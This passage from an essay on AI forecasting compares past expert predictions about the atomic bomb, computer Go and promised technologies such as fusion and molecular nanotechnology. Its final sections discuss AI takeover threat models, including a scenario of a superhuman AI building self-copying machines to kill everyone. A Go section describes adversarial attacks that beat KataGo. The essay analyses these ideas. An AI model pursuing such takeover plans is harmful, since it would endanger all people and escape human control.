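| 500 | 7 | about 145,000 |
| 1,000 | fewer than 1 | about 21 million |

When a pile's multiplication factor is 0.99, 39.6% of the neutrons cause another fission and the chain reaction dies out. At 1.01, the share is only 0.8 percentage points higher, at 40.4%, but the reaction keeps growing until somebody stops it.

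Fermi built dozens of experimental piles out of uranium and very pure graphite, which slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. In the autumn of 1941 he measured a neutron multiplication factor of about 0.87. On 2 December 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, his team raised it to about 1.0006, just enough for the chain reaction to sustain itself. Herbert Anderson, who helped build the pile, credited Szilard with inventing the chain reaction eight years earlier. In a recollection published by the American Institute of Physics, Szilard said that he shook Fermi's hand and told him it would go down as a black day in human history.

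The pile produced about half a watt. A year earlier, Fermi's piles had produced no useful energy, so anyone judging by energy output would have seen no progress. Fermi could see progress because he knew to measure the neutron multiplication factor and knew that it had to pass 1.

### Was Rutherford hiding what he feared?

The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford's later dismissals of nuclear energy were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible new weapon (quoted in *Advent calendar #23*). If so, the most famous failed dismissal in physics did not reflect what Rutherford expected.

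Rutherford did worry about atomic weapons. In 1916 he said he hoped nobody would learn to release atomic energy until people had learned to live in peace. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports this fear, and the Spectator's 1950 article *Rutherford and the Atom* says he had spoken of the possibility with disquiet. Around 1930 he approached Maurice Hankey, secretary of the committee that planned Britain's defence, and suggested that work on the nucleus might one day matter to the country. Hankey thought Rutherford was serious, but Badash and colleagues find it hard to tell whether the remark was more than idle talk.

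The best evidence against Jenkin's claim that Rutherford misled the public is a private letter. In January 1922 Rutherford told his old friend Arthur Smithells, a chemist, not to worry about atomic disintegration, because if it were feasible it would have happened long ago on so old a planet. He added, "I sleep quite soundly at nights." His public doubts also long predate the discovery of the neutron. In 1914 he called the control of radioactive decay unpromising, and *The Power of the Atom*, a 1923 newspaper report, describes him as doubtful that anyone could tame the atom. In the January 1936 lecture, which *Nature* printed, he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce them efficiently. Jenkin could reply that Rutherford changed his mind later and kept up the old line as a disguise, but someone trying to delay the bomb is unlikely to have published the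 most promising route to it.

Rutherford was probably sincere in 1933, and less certain by 1936. Ord says Rutherford's sincerity makes no difference to his argument, because the public could not trust the leading authority's confident statement either way. Aird replies that if Jenkin is right, we should draw a narrower lesson, which is to distrust experts who may have a reason to play something down. Aird's distinction is sound, but it matters little here because Jenkin's thesis is probably false.

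The reasoning in the letter to Smithells is more instructive than the moonshine speech. Le Conte had argued in the same way that if a heavy flying machine were possible, nature would have produced a heavy bird. Frisch made the same mistake in 1939 when a colleague suggested a chain reaction. He concluded that it could not happen because uranium deposits existed. Ore in the ground is too impure, and contains too much of the wrong kind of uranium, to explode, but a builder can change both. Besides, chain reactions had occurred in nature. In 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon had sustained them about two billion years ago.

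### Fermi's ten percent

As soon as Szilard heard about fission, he expected it to release neutrons. Uranium has about 1.6 neutrons for every proton, and stable elements of medium weight have fewer than 1.5, so the two fragments should have some to spare. He wanted to keep this from Germany, and around the beginning of February 1939 he asked the physicist Isidor Rabi, who had agreed with Rutherford in 1933, to talk to Fermi. In reminiscences published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled Rabi reporting that Fermi had said "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi why, he said there was only a "remote possibility" of neutrons and a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by that, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him those odds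 of dying.

In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that Fermi then reconsidered. Szilard, whose tape-recorded memories are the usual source for the story, said instead that the disagreement lasted. Both men wanted to be conservative, but to Fermi this meant playing down the possibility, and to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. The situation changed on 3 March, when Szilard and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in an experiment. Fermi's own apparatus soon detected them too.

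Aird points out that ten percent may have been a good forecast. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a ten percent chance, one in ten of them happens, and this could have been one of those. To find out, we would need many more of Fermi's predictions, chosen without knowing which had failed.

Whether Fermi's ten percent was reasonable depends on which question he was answering. It looks too low as the chance that fission releases neutrons. Robert Oppenheimer, who had just offered a proof that fission was impossible, suggested within minutes of seeing the evidence that it should also release neutrons. Ten percent is easier to defend as the chance of a working chain reaction in ordinary uranium, because the Chicago pile succeeded by only a small margin.

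One commenter thought Aird had missed the point, because a correct forecast that misleads listeners is hardly better than a wrong one. If experts habitually say "remote" when they privately believe ten percent, nobody can learn from them whether a technology is close. The commenter added that Fermi's exact number mattered less than the fact that he lacked most of the information he needed. Aird accepted that most people would take "remote possibility" to mean far less than ten percent, but answered that listeners can ask for a number.

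The commenter is right about the harm, and Aird's remedy is the right one. Rabi asked one question and learned that an apparent dismissal stood for a probability high enough to call for action. We have no record of anyone asking Rutherford or Bohr the same question, so we don't know what probabilities they had in mind. When an AI researcher calls takeover a remote possibility, it is worth asking what they mean by "remote", as Rabi did.

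### How much did secrecy matter?

Yudkowsky adds that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Aird objects that the bomb was a secret military project from early on, while AI research is much more open, so AI may not surprise people in the same way.

Nuclear research stayed open for longer than Aird suggests. In a 1920s article, Winston Churchill, advised by the physicist Frederick Lindemann, asked whether a bomb the size of an orange might destroy a town (International Churchill Society, 2022). In February 1939 an American science magazine connected fission with explosives, if only to calm its readers. In April Bohr told a meeting in Washington that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235, the rare kind that splits most easily, could wreck the area for miles around a laboratory. A week later the *New York Times* described a hypothetical crater reaching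 halfway from New York to Philadelphia. Szilard tried to stop physicists from publishing, but the attempt collapsed when Joliot-Curie's group reported the neutrons from fission in *Nature*. Badash and colleagues date effective self-censorship in the United States to mid-1940. They conclude that any literate person in 1939 could have known that such weapons were conceivable.

Most well-informed physicists still doubted that anyone would build a bomb soon. Bohr said in April 1939 that it would take "the entire efforts of a country", which was nearly right, since the project eventually cost two billion dollars. Lindemann advised Churchill that year that a bomb was not practical. In the spring of 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls revived British interest by calculating that a bomb needed a few kilograms of uranium-235 instead of tons. Secrecy kept both that result and Fermi's rising multiplication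 factor from the public.

Secrecy therefore explains much of the surprise in 1945 about when the bomb arrived, but it can't explain why fission astonished physicists in January 1939, because they were reading each other's papers every week.

AI research has become less open since Aird wrote in 2020. One commenter predicted this, and said that what matters is whether research is closed when the most important advances happen. The leading companies now have stronger models than the ones they release. But unlike the builders of the bomb, they sell their product to the public, so outsiders can usually test models not far behind the best. That would change if a company stopped selling its best systems and used them only for its own research.

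People inside the AI companies might still know less than Fermi did. He could predict from theory what would happen when the neutron multiplication factor passed 1, and nobody has a comparable theory for superhuman AI. Openness would help outsiders see what the companies see, but a discovery as unexpected as fission would surprise the companies too.

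## Why did experts expect Go to resist computers for longer?

Go is the only one of the three usual failed dismissals that concerns AI itself. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, Go was the obvious next target. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by the Google-owned London company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players.

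### Why Go was harder than chess

A chess program works by searching through its possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that chess has about 35 legal moves per turn and lasts about 80 turns, while Go has about 250 legal moves per turn and lasts about 150 turns. That gives roughly 35⁸⁰, or 10¹²³, possible games of chess and 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible games of Go.

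These numbers explain only part of Go's difficulty. Computers beat the best chess players without searching all 10¹²³ possible games, because a program can stop after a few moves and estimate who is ahead. Looking eight moves ahead in chess means checking about two trillion sequences. With the same effort, a Go program can look about five moves ahead, a disadvantage that doesn't by itself make the game hopeless for computers.

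Estimating who is winning was the bigger of the two problems, according to *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, a 2014 IEEE Spectrum article by Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto, who had built Go programs at the University of Alberta. A chess program can roughly estimate who is winning by adding up the pieces, with a queen worth more than a pawn, and adjusting for where they stand. Go stones are all alike, and their value depends on which of them the opponent will eventually capture, perhaps a hundred moves later. Human masters judge this by experience, and nobody knew how to express their judgment as a formula.

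### The forecasts

The best-known forecast came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, who told the *New York Times* in 1997 that it might be a hundred years, "maybe even longer", before a computer beat people at Go. He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of study. In 2016 Hut told the same reporter, in an article that Deccan Herald reprinted, that he had been "way off".

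Hut was an outsider to computer Go, much as Newcomb was to aeronautics, but Rémi Coulom was an expert in the field. He wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs, and helped invent the method that all the strongest programs then used. In May 2014 he told *Wired* that a machine might need ten more years to win without a head start, and added that he did not like making predictions. A machine won without a head start less than two years later.

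| When | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist | Perhaps a hundred years or more | 19 years |
| About 2004 | Jonathan Schaeffer, game researcher | Not in his lifetime | About 12 years |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | Four years, from extending the trend | 5 years |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, Go programmer | Maybe ten years | Under 2 years |
| Early 2015 | Michael Bowling, game researcher | Five years at most | About 1 year |
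| January 2016 | Lee Sedol, Go champion | Confident of beating AlphaGo | Lost 4–1 |
| March 2016 | Ke Jie, Go champion | 60–70% chance of beating AlphaGo | Lost 3–0 in 2017 |

DeepMind's announcement made the experts look more united than they were. In *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote that experts had predicted the win was at least ten years away. Silver and colleagues cite three publications for the same claim, from 2000, 2002 and 2014. Anyone who made that prediction in 2000 or 2002 was right, so only the 2014 article, which quoted Coulom, could have been wrong.

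Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who in early 2016 analysed AlphaGo's first victory, knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go. He had heard Bowling's estimate at a conference. He also reported that a gathering of game-AI experts had agreed, about a year earlier, that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. Brundage published these recollections after the result was known, so they may be biased in the optimists' favour, but Yamashita made his extrapolation in 2011, years before the result.

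None of these people called the goal impossible. Schaeffer came closest, but by 2014 he thought it plausible that a computer would soon beat the best players. Researchers had thought that one route to the goal, a formula that could score a Go position, was intractable.

The players' forecasts failed for a simpler reason. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015, but Stuart Russell said in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) that the world's best player was considerably stronger, though he would not confidently predict that human supremacy would last much longer. According to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Schaeffer expected Lee Sedol to win, while Hajin Lee, a professional player, gave him and AlphaGo even chances. All three were judging the October program, which DeepMind had five months to improve. Ke Jie had less excuse, because the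 headline that Asia Pacific Memo cites for his estimate is dated 10 March, the day after Lee Sedol lost the first game.

### From random games to neural networks

The first breakthrough came around 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which doesn't need a scoring formula. The program evaluates a position by playing it out to the end many times, with random moves for both sides, and counting the wins. If it wins 73% of the random games that start with move A and only 54% of those that start with move B, A is probably better. The program keeps these counts for every position it has tried and spends most of its remaining time on the promising ones. When time runs out, it usually picks the move with the most wins, not the highest win percentage, because 65,000 wins out of 100,000 games are stronger evidence than 7 out of 10.

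Programs improved quickly. In August 2009 the Alberta program Fuego beat a top professional on a small 9-by-9 board. On the full board, Crazy Stone later beat a professional who had given it four free moves. Progress then slowed, as Schaeffer and his co-authors noted in IEEE Spectrum, and the slowdown may explain Coulom's caution in the same year.

The second breakthrough came from image recognition. Late in 2014, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, programmers began to consider deep neural networks, which had recently become very good at classifying pictures. A Go board can be treated as a picture with 361 pixels. David Silver and Aja Huang, who later led the work on AlphaGo, helped write *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), which describes a network that chose its moves without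 any search. It won 11% of its games against Pachi, a good program that simulated 100,000 games per move. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015) reports that by the following winter, Facebook's darkforest had combined a network with search and reached the rank of a strong amateur, level with the best existing programs.

AlphaGo used two kinds of network. DeepMind first trained a policy network, which suggests moves, on 30 million positions from games between strong human players. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time, up from a previous record of 44%. The researchers then had it play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to favor moves that led to wins. The improved network beat Pachi, another Go program, in 85% of games without using search.

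The value network estimated who would win from the position alone, which people had thought intractable. The first attempt failed because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. DeepMind solved this by having the policy network play 30 million games against itself and training the value network on a single position from each.

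During a real game, AlphaGo used both networks to guide a tree search. Each possible move had a score, which was its average result so far plus a bonus proportional to

*P* / (1 + *N*),

where *P* is the probability that the policy network gives the move and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move with a probability of 40% starts with twenty times the bonus of a move with 2%, but after 19 tries its bonus has shrunk to the same size. The search therefore starts with moves a strong human might play and turns to stranger ones if those disappoint. To judge each new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast simulated game.

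AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games in October 2015, though Fan won two of their five faster, informal games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol 4–1 (Science News, *Year in review*, 2016). After the first game, Lee told reporters, "I never thought I would lose" (The Christian Science Monitor, *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player*).

### Was AlphaGo a jump?

A forecast can fail because progress suddenly sped up, or because the forecaster overlooked steady progress. The difference matters for AI takeover because if AI improves steadily, people will probably see weaker systems cause smaller problems before any system could take control, but they may not get that warning if it improves suddenly. In 2021 Yudkowsky argued about which kind of progress to expect with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback,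 and Go was one of their test cases.

In January 2016 Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend, citing DeepMind's paper. But the paper reported people's forecasts rather than a trend in actual progress. Christiano instead measured playing strength in stones. One stone is the gap between neighbouring amateur ranks, or about 230 points on the Elo rating scale, and a player who is one stone stronger wins about 79% of the time. By Christiano's account, programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, roughly in line with that trend.

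Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen the measure in hindsight to make the history look smooth. He also thought that going from a good amateur to the top of the professional ranks was an enormous leap to make in four years. Christiano answered that the graph he relied on dated from 2014, and that measuring in stones was equivalent to measuring in Elo points. But he partly conceded after calculating the progress made by DeepMind's 2017 program, which learned without any human games. It was about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for extra hardware and flaws in the ratings, he still estimated that it was about ten years ahead.

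Another reason not to be surprised, Brundage had argued, was that DeepMind spent far more on Go than anyone before it. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, while Facebook had one or two working on Go, and its largest version ran on 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. He thought AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the simple trend, but found it unclear whether it beat a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort.

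The hardware used during play cannot explain much of the gap. The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui had more than twenty times as many chips as the single-machine version, but it won only 77% of games between them, a gain of a little under one stone. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) likewise concludes from DeepMind's data that exponential growth in hardware produced only roughly linear growth in Elo. The single-machine version still won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and beat Crazy Stone 77% of the time after giving it four free moves. If Crazy Stone gained from hardware at the same rate as AlphaGo, it would have needed something like a million times more hardware to catch up.

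Brundage's argument is stronger for the remaining factors, which are the people, the training and the ideas. Computer Go had been a small field of hobbyists and academics, and a large, well-funded team found improvements they had missed. Christiano gives the same explanation for why Go programs could improve suddenly, and infers that such jumps become rarer as a technology attracts more money. If he is right, AlphaGo is a poor guide to the development of superhuman AI, which is already one of the most expensive projects in history. Yudkowsky replies that a small technical step can have a very large effect. He says AlphaGo contained few new ideas but still broke the trend in playing strength.

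Both are partly right about Go. Anyone following the field in 2015 could see the ingredients and knew that Google had bought DeepMind, which was publishing on the game. But nobody could have predicted the size of the improvement from past trends, because those trends included no team like DeepMind's. "On trend given the resources" is a fair description in hindsight, but it would have helped forecasters only if they had guessed the resources.

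### How people beat the programs again

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that programs much stronger than any human still had a serious weakness. The researchers trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a free superhuman program. The opponent won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, which KataGo failed to defend until it was too late. The trick worked even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a good Go player, learned to do it without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

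KataGo's developer tried to fix this by adding examples of the attack to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an attacker retrained against the December 2023 version won 65% of games. The developer added examples of the new attack in February 2024. Another retrained attacker then won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which was searching about 65,000 positions per move, far more than the December version had. The fixes made the attack harder to carry out but did not remove the weakness, even though a human can easily see how to respond to the attack.

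The old forecasts were still wrong, because they were about beating champions in ordinary play. But the attack is a reason not to assume that an AI that outperforms people on average has no weaknesses they could exploit. People resisting a hostile AI could take some comfort from that, though the attackers found it by playing a frozen copy of KataGo over and over, which a hostile AI might not allow. The failed repairs are less comforting, because they show that developers can know exactly what is wrong with a system and still be unable to train it away.

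### What Go made easy

Go suits machine learning unusually well. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and a computer can finish a game in moments and determine the winner with certainty. This let DeepMind generate 30 million games. Nobody can run a company or fight a war 30 million times to find out what works, so AlphaGo's success is weak evidence of how soon AI will master tasks like those.

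The forecasters were also wrong about what winning would take. The *Times* reporter who interviewed Hut wrote in 1997 that beating a Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". After Lee's defeat he no longer thought so. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told him that AlphaGo could not even play a similar game with different rules, and needed millions of examples where a person seems to need a few. Her description was accurate, so he had good reason to change his mind. He and Hut had overestimated how much general intelligence Go requires, which is a different mistake from underestimating how soon machines would have it.

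## Which promised technologies failed to arrive, and why?

AlphaGo settled the argument about Go in a week. No single event can settle such an argument the other way, because a technology that has not arrived may still be coming. Sceptics about superhuman AI therefore do best with promises that had a date attached, or at least a generation in mind. These are six of the best known:

| Technology | Promise | Position in late 2026 |
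|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a UN conference on atomic energy, expected controlled fusion within two decades | No plant supplies electricity |
| Nuclear electricity | In 1954 Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, expected the next generation to have power "too cheap to meter" | About 9% of the world's electricity, and customers still have meters |
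| Supersonic passenger travel | In the 1960s airlines took options on more than 100 Concordes | No service since 2003 |
| Flying cars | In 1940 Henry Ford said that a combined aeroplane and car was coming | Prototypes and small aircraft, but nothing people use as a car |
| Settlements in space | In 1974 the physicist Gerard O'Neill thought a colony of 10,000 people possible by 1988 | Usually about ten people at a time, on two space stations |
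| Molecular nanotechnology | In the late 1990s its advocates expected it around 2010 to 2015 | Laboratory workers can place pairs of carbon atoms one at a time |

No known law of physics rules out any of the six technologies. Engineers built three of them in some form, but too few people were willing to pay for them.

### Fusion

A fusion reactor has to push together hydrogen nuclei, which repel each other because they are all positively charged. The fuel must be hotter than 100 million degrees and stay hot and dense long enough to release more energy than it loses. Physicists multiply the temperature, the density and the time the heat stays in, and the product has to pass a known threshold. The British engineer John Lawson worked out a threshold of this kind in 1955.

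Early optimists about fusion underestimated how quickly heat leaks out of a magnetic field. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, who had helped split the first nucleus by machine, said he was 90% certain that a British device called ZETA had produced fusion. Within months his colleagues found that the neutrons they had taken as evidence came from a different process.

The performance of the best fusion machines improved more than a thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers instead of magnets, delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel pellet and got 3.15 megajoules back. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment returned about 1% of the energy it used. A power plant would also have to make its own tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and its walls would have to withstand years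 of neutron bombardment. Nobody has demonstrated either at full scale.

Some of the delay was a political choice. In 1980 the US Congress passed a law that called for a demonstration fusion plant around 2000, but fusion budgets then fell for most of the next two decades. Advocates can fairly say that nobody tested their forecast under the conditions they asked for. A lack of funding is a less convincing explanation for the delays at ITER, an international reactor in France that has cost more than $20 billion. Its partners planned in 2006 to switch it on in 2016, and they now expect to start research in 2034.

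Fusion shows that steady progress on the right measure doesn't reveal how many other parts of a technology are still missing. Fermi could measure how close his reactor was to a self-sustaining chain reaction, and he reached that target in about a year. Fusion researchers have had an equally good measure, and it has risen for half a century, but they still don't have a power plant.

### Machines that worked but cost too much

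Historians disagree about whether Strauss meant fission or a secret fusion project when he promised power too cheap to meter. The phrase became a joke about fission because people could see why it was wrong. Uranium is cheap, but reactors are not. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion and can produce about 17.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the owners have to pay lenders and shareholders 7% a year, the sum is as follows:

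- Annual cost of capital: $35 billion × 0.07 = $2.45 billion.
- Cost per kilowatt-hour: $2.45 billion ÷ 17.6 billion = about 14 cents.

Fuel adds only about half a cent per kilowatt-hour to the cost of nuclear power, so even free uranium would hardly lower electricity bills. Regulators made American reactors more expensive by changing safety rules during construction, and Vogtle was unusually expensive. But under any reform, customers would still have had to pay for concrete, steel and power lines.

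Concorde worked as its designers promised. It carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. Its sonic boom was so loud that in 1973 American regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land, which removed many of the best routes. Most of the airlines with options to buy Concorde dropped them, and only 14 of the planes ever entered service. President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban in 2025, so we may soon learn how much of the failure was due to regulation and how much to ticket prices.

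Flying cars have worked since 1949, when the American engineer Moulton Taylor flew his Aerocar, which had detachable wings. He built only about half a dozen. A flying car that takes off vertically needs no runway but uses a lot of power. To hover, a one-tonne craft whose rotors sweep ten square metres needs almost 200 kilowatts even if the rotors are perfectly efficient, more than ten times what a one-tonne car needs on a motorway. Vertical-takeoff craft are also noisy, and an engine failure is much worse in the air than on the road.

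Rodney Brooks, who compared talk of superhuman AI to magic, published dated forecasts about cars, robots and spaceflight in January 2018 and has graded them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he recalls an industry forecast that electric air taxis would earn $1.5 billion worldwide in 2025. They earned nothing from passenger flights, and Lilium, one of the leading companies, had gone bankrupt twice. A newspaper reporter was able to fly a one-seat machine that costs $190,000, after seven days of training.

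O'Neill's space colony depended on the cheap launches that NASA had promised from the space shuttle, but the shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year. By Brooks's count, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 582 times by the start of 2026, and he admits that he didn't foresee launches becoming so frequent. Yet only 28 people went into orbit in 2025, fewer than in the shuttle's best years. Companies will pay for satellite launches, but there is hardly any paying demand for living in space. According to Brooks, no published plan provides the protection that settlers would need on the journey to Mars. SpaceX once aimed to land cargo there by 2022. Brooks thought he was being cautious when he said 2026 at the earliest, and he now doubts that anyone will walk on Mars before 2040.

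### Drexler's nanotechnology

Nanotechnology matters most here because writers on AI takeover have used it to explain how an AI could defeat humanity. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that would build objects by bringing reactive molecules together at precise locations. He called this nanotechnology, but when others began using that word for many kinds of ordinary materials science, he switched to "molecular manufacturing".

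Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by a large grant-maker, lists the performance figures Drexler calculated in 1992. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second. A factory would build a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), and the number of factories could double just as quickly.

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A device that placed two atoms at a time, a million times a second, would place 2 × 10¹⁰ atoms in 10,000 seconds, so the factory would need about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ devices to assemble a kilogram in that time. Nobody could build that many one by one, but if the stock doubled every 10,000 seconds, one device could become that many in 51 doublings, or about six days. Drexler's hopes of enormous wealth depended on this kind of growth, as did his warning that self-copying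 machines could threaten life on Earth.

Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, said molecular assemblers were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which he and Drexler argued about this.

Smalley originally objected that a machine would need fingers to control a reaction, because it would have to hold every atom near the place where the bond forms. He argued that the fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. When two molecules react, most of their atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so a machine only has to bring the molecules together in the right position. Enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that assemble proteins) already do this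 without fingers.

Smalley responded to the mention of enzymes. He accepted that they do precise chemistry, but argued that they need water and that nothing that works in water can make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning arms would bring the molecules together instead. Because molecules would meet only where the machine put them, he argued, most unwanted reactions would not happen. If a reaction still went wrong, the designer could choose different molecules or a different product.

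In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually produce the wrong reaction, just as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love. He suspected that the list of reactions that would work reliably was "very, very short".

Drexler won the argument about fingers, since Smalley had attacked a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. Smalley's inference from enzymes to water was also weak, because Drexler had used enzymes only as an analogy. But the short list was a good objection. Drexler could show by calculation that some reactions ought to work, but a factory needs a great many reactions that actually work. A US National Academy of Sciences committee took much the same view in 2006. Open Philanthropy reports that the committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations but did not think they could predict what such factories would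 achieve. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, and said it had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that the machines were possible.

Smalley was open about another motive. He thought talk of dangerous nanomachines could frighten the public and cost the whole field its funding. Drexler accused him of trying to calm people with false claims of impossibility. Aird advises distrusting experts who have a reason to play something down. That advice applies better to Smalley than to Rutherford, but we still have to judge Smalley's arguments on their merits.

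### Ten months of blurred pictures

The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, tried to build what Drexler had described. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by the computational physicist titotal, gives the fullest account of the effort. It reports that the group planned to demonstrate the basic reaction on diamond, assemble complex structures, and then run many assemblers in parallel, all by 2023. Commercial nanofactories were to follow by 2030.

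Almost all the work was theoretical. In one paper, the group simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Friction hardly exists at this scale, so the tool has to bond to the atoms it carries. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall, and then ripping your hand away. In the simulation, the germanium-tipped tool pulled the atoms back off the surface four times out of five, and the silicon-tipped tool did so every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

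The only experimenter on the project was Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who had begun as a critic. In ten months his group got only a few blurred images of a diamond surface. Experimenters working on silicon can usually repair a damaged microscope tip on the spot, but those working on diamond have to move the tip to a metal sample for repair and then back. Diamond surfaces are also much harder to prepare. Moriarty switched to silicon and had more success, but he was not depositing carbon. titotal concluded in 2023 that the field was "fairly dead", but said a new technique might revive it.

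A new technique did revive it. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe building with carbon at a company in Ottawa, and Freitas and Merkle are among the authors. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. The Ottawa group turned this round. Tall molecules stand on the lower surface and act as the tips, while a flat silicon chip above them is the building site. Each carbon pair goes into place as follows:

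1. The experimenters remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which leaves two reactive spots.
2. They strip a protective iodine atom from one of the standing molecules, exposing a pair of carbon atoms.
3. They line up the two, set the voltage to zero, and bring them together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre.
4. The carbon bonds to the silicon. As the surfaces separate, the carbon's bond to the old molecule breaks and the pair stays on the chip.

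The group arranged nine pairs in an X and also joined pairs into chains of four atoms. Across four kinds of step, 327 of 351 attempts (about 93%) gave the intended result.

Smalley had predicted that mechanical pushing would mostly cause the wrong reaction, and he was wrong about the reaction tested here. The results don't contradict his short list, because they cover only one kind of tool and one kind of cargo, at four degrees above absolute zero. The placements are also far less reliable than Drexler needs. At a 93% success rate, nine in a row succeed about half the time, and a hundred in a row succeed less than once in a thousand tries. A one-kilogram object would take more than 10²⁵ placements. The group has reached roughly the first stage of the old plan, on an easier material, three years after the third stage was due.

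Drexler closed his open letter with one of Smalley's own sayings, which resembles Clarke's first law: a scientist who says something is possible is probably underestimating how long it will take, and one who says it is impossible is probably wrong. So far, the saying has proved more accurate than Smalley's objections or the dates advocates predicted.

### Nanotechnology in takeover scenarios

In 2022 Yudkowsky described what he considered a lower bound on how a superhuman AI could kill everyone. The AI would design "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world, hide in people's blood and strike at the same moment. titotal could trace the phrase only to Yudkowsky, who has since mostly talked about "covalently bonded" machines. In his scenario, an AI that killed the people who run its power stations would need another way to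 keep its computers running, and self-copying machines could provide one.

The case Yudkowsky now makes with Soares relies less on Drexler. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book, points to algae as solar-powered factories. They are a few thousandths of a millimetre wide and can double in number in less than a day. Ribosomes already follow instructions to build almost any protein, and cells can use proteins to make other materials, such as bone, which partly answers Smalley's complaint about the limits of water-based chemistry. Yudkowsky and Soares add that evolution can only make small changes to what exists, so an intelligent designer should be able to do better.

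Living cells are much better evidence than drawings of a nanofactory because they prove that microscopic self-copying machines can exist, though not that anyone can quickly design new ones to order. The supplement concedes that physical possibility does not guarantee that engineers will succeed. It also concedes that an AI would have to run experiments, but says these would probably not delay a superintelligence for long.

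Moriarty's ten months are a reason for doubt. Calculations had not revealed the practical problem with diamond, and faster thinking does not make a damaged tip recover sooner. But the Ottawa group got around the problem by choosing a different surface and turning the microscope upside down, and a superhuman AI should be good at coming up with design ideas like these. The history of nanotechnology makes a takeover within days of an AI's creation look less likely, but it is much less reassuring about a takeover that takes years to prepare.

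### Yudkowsky's own failed promise

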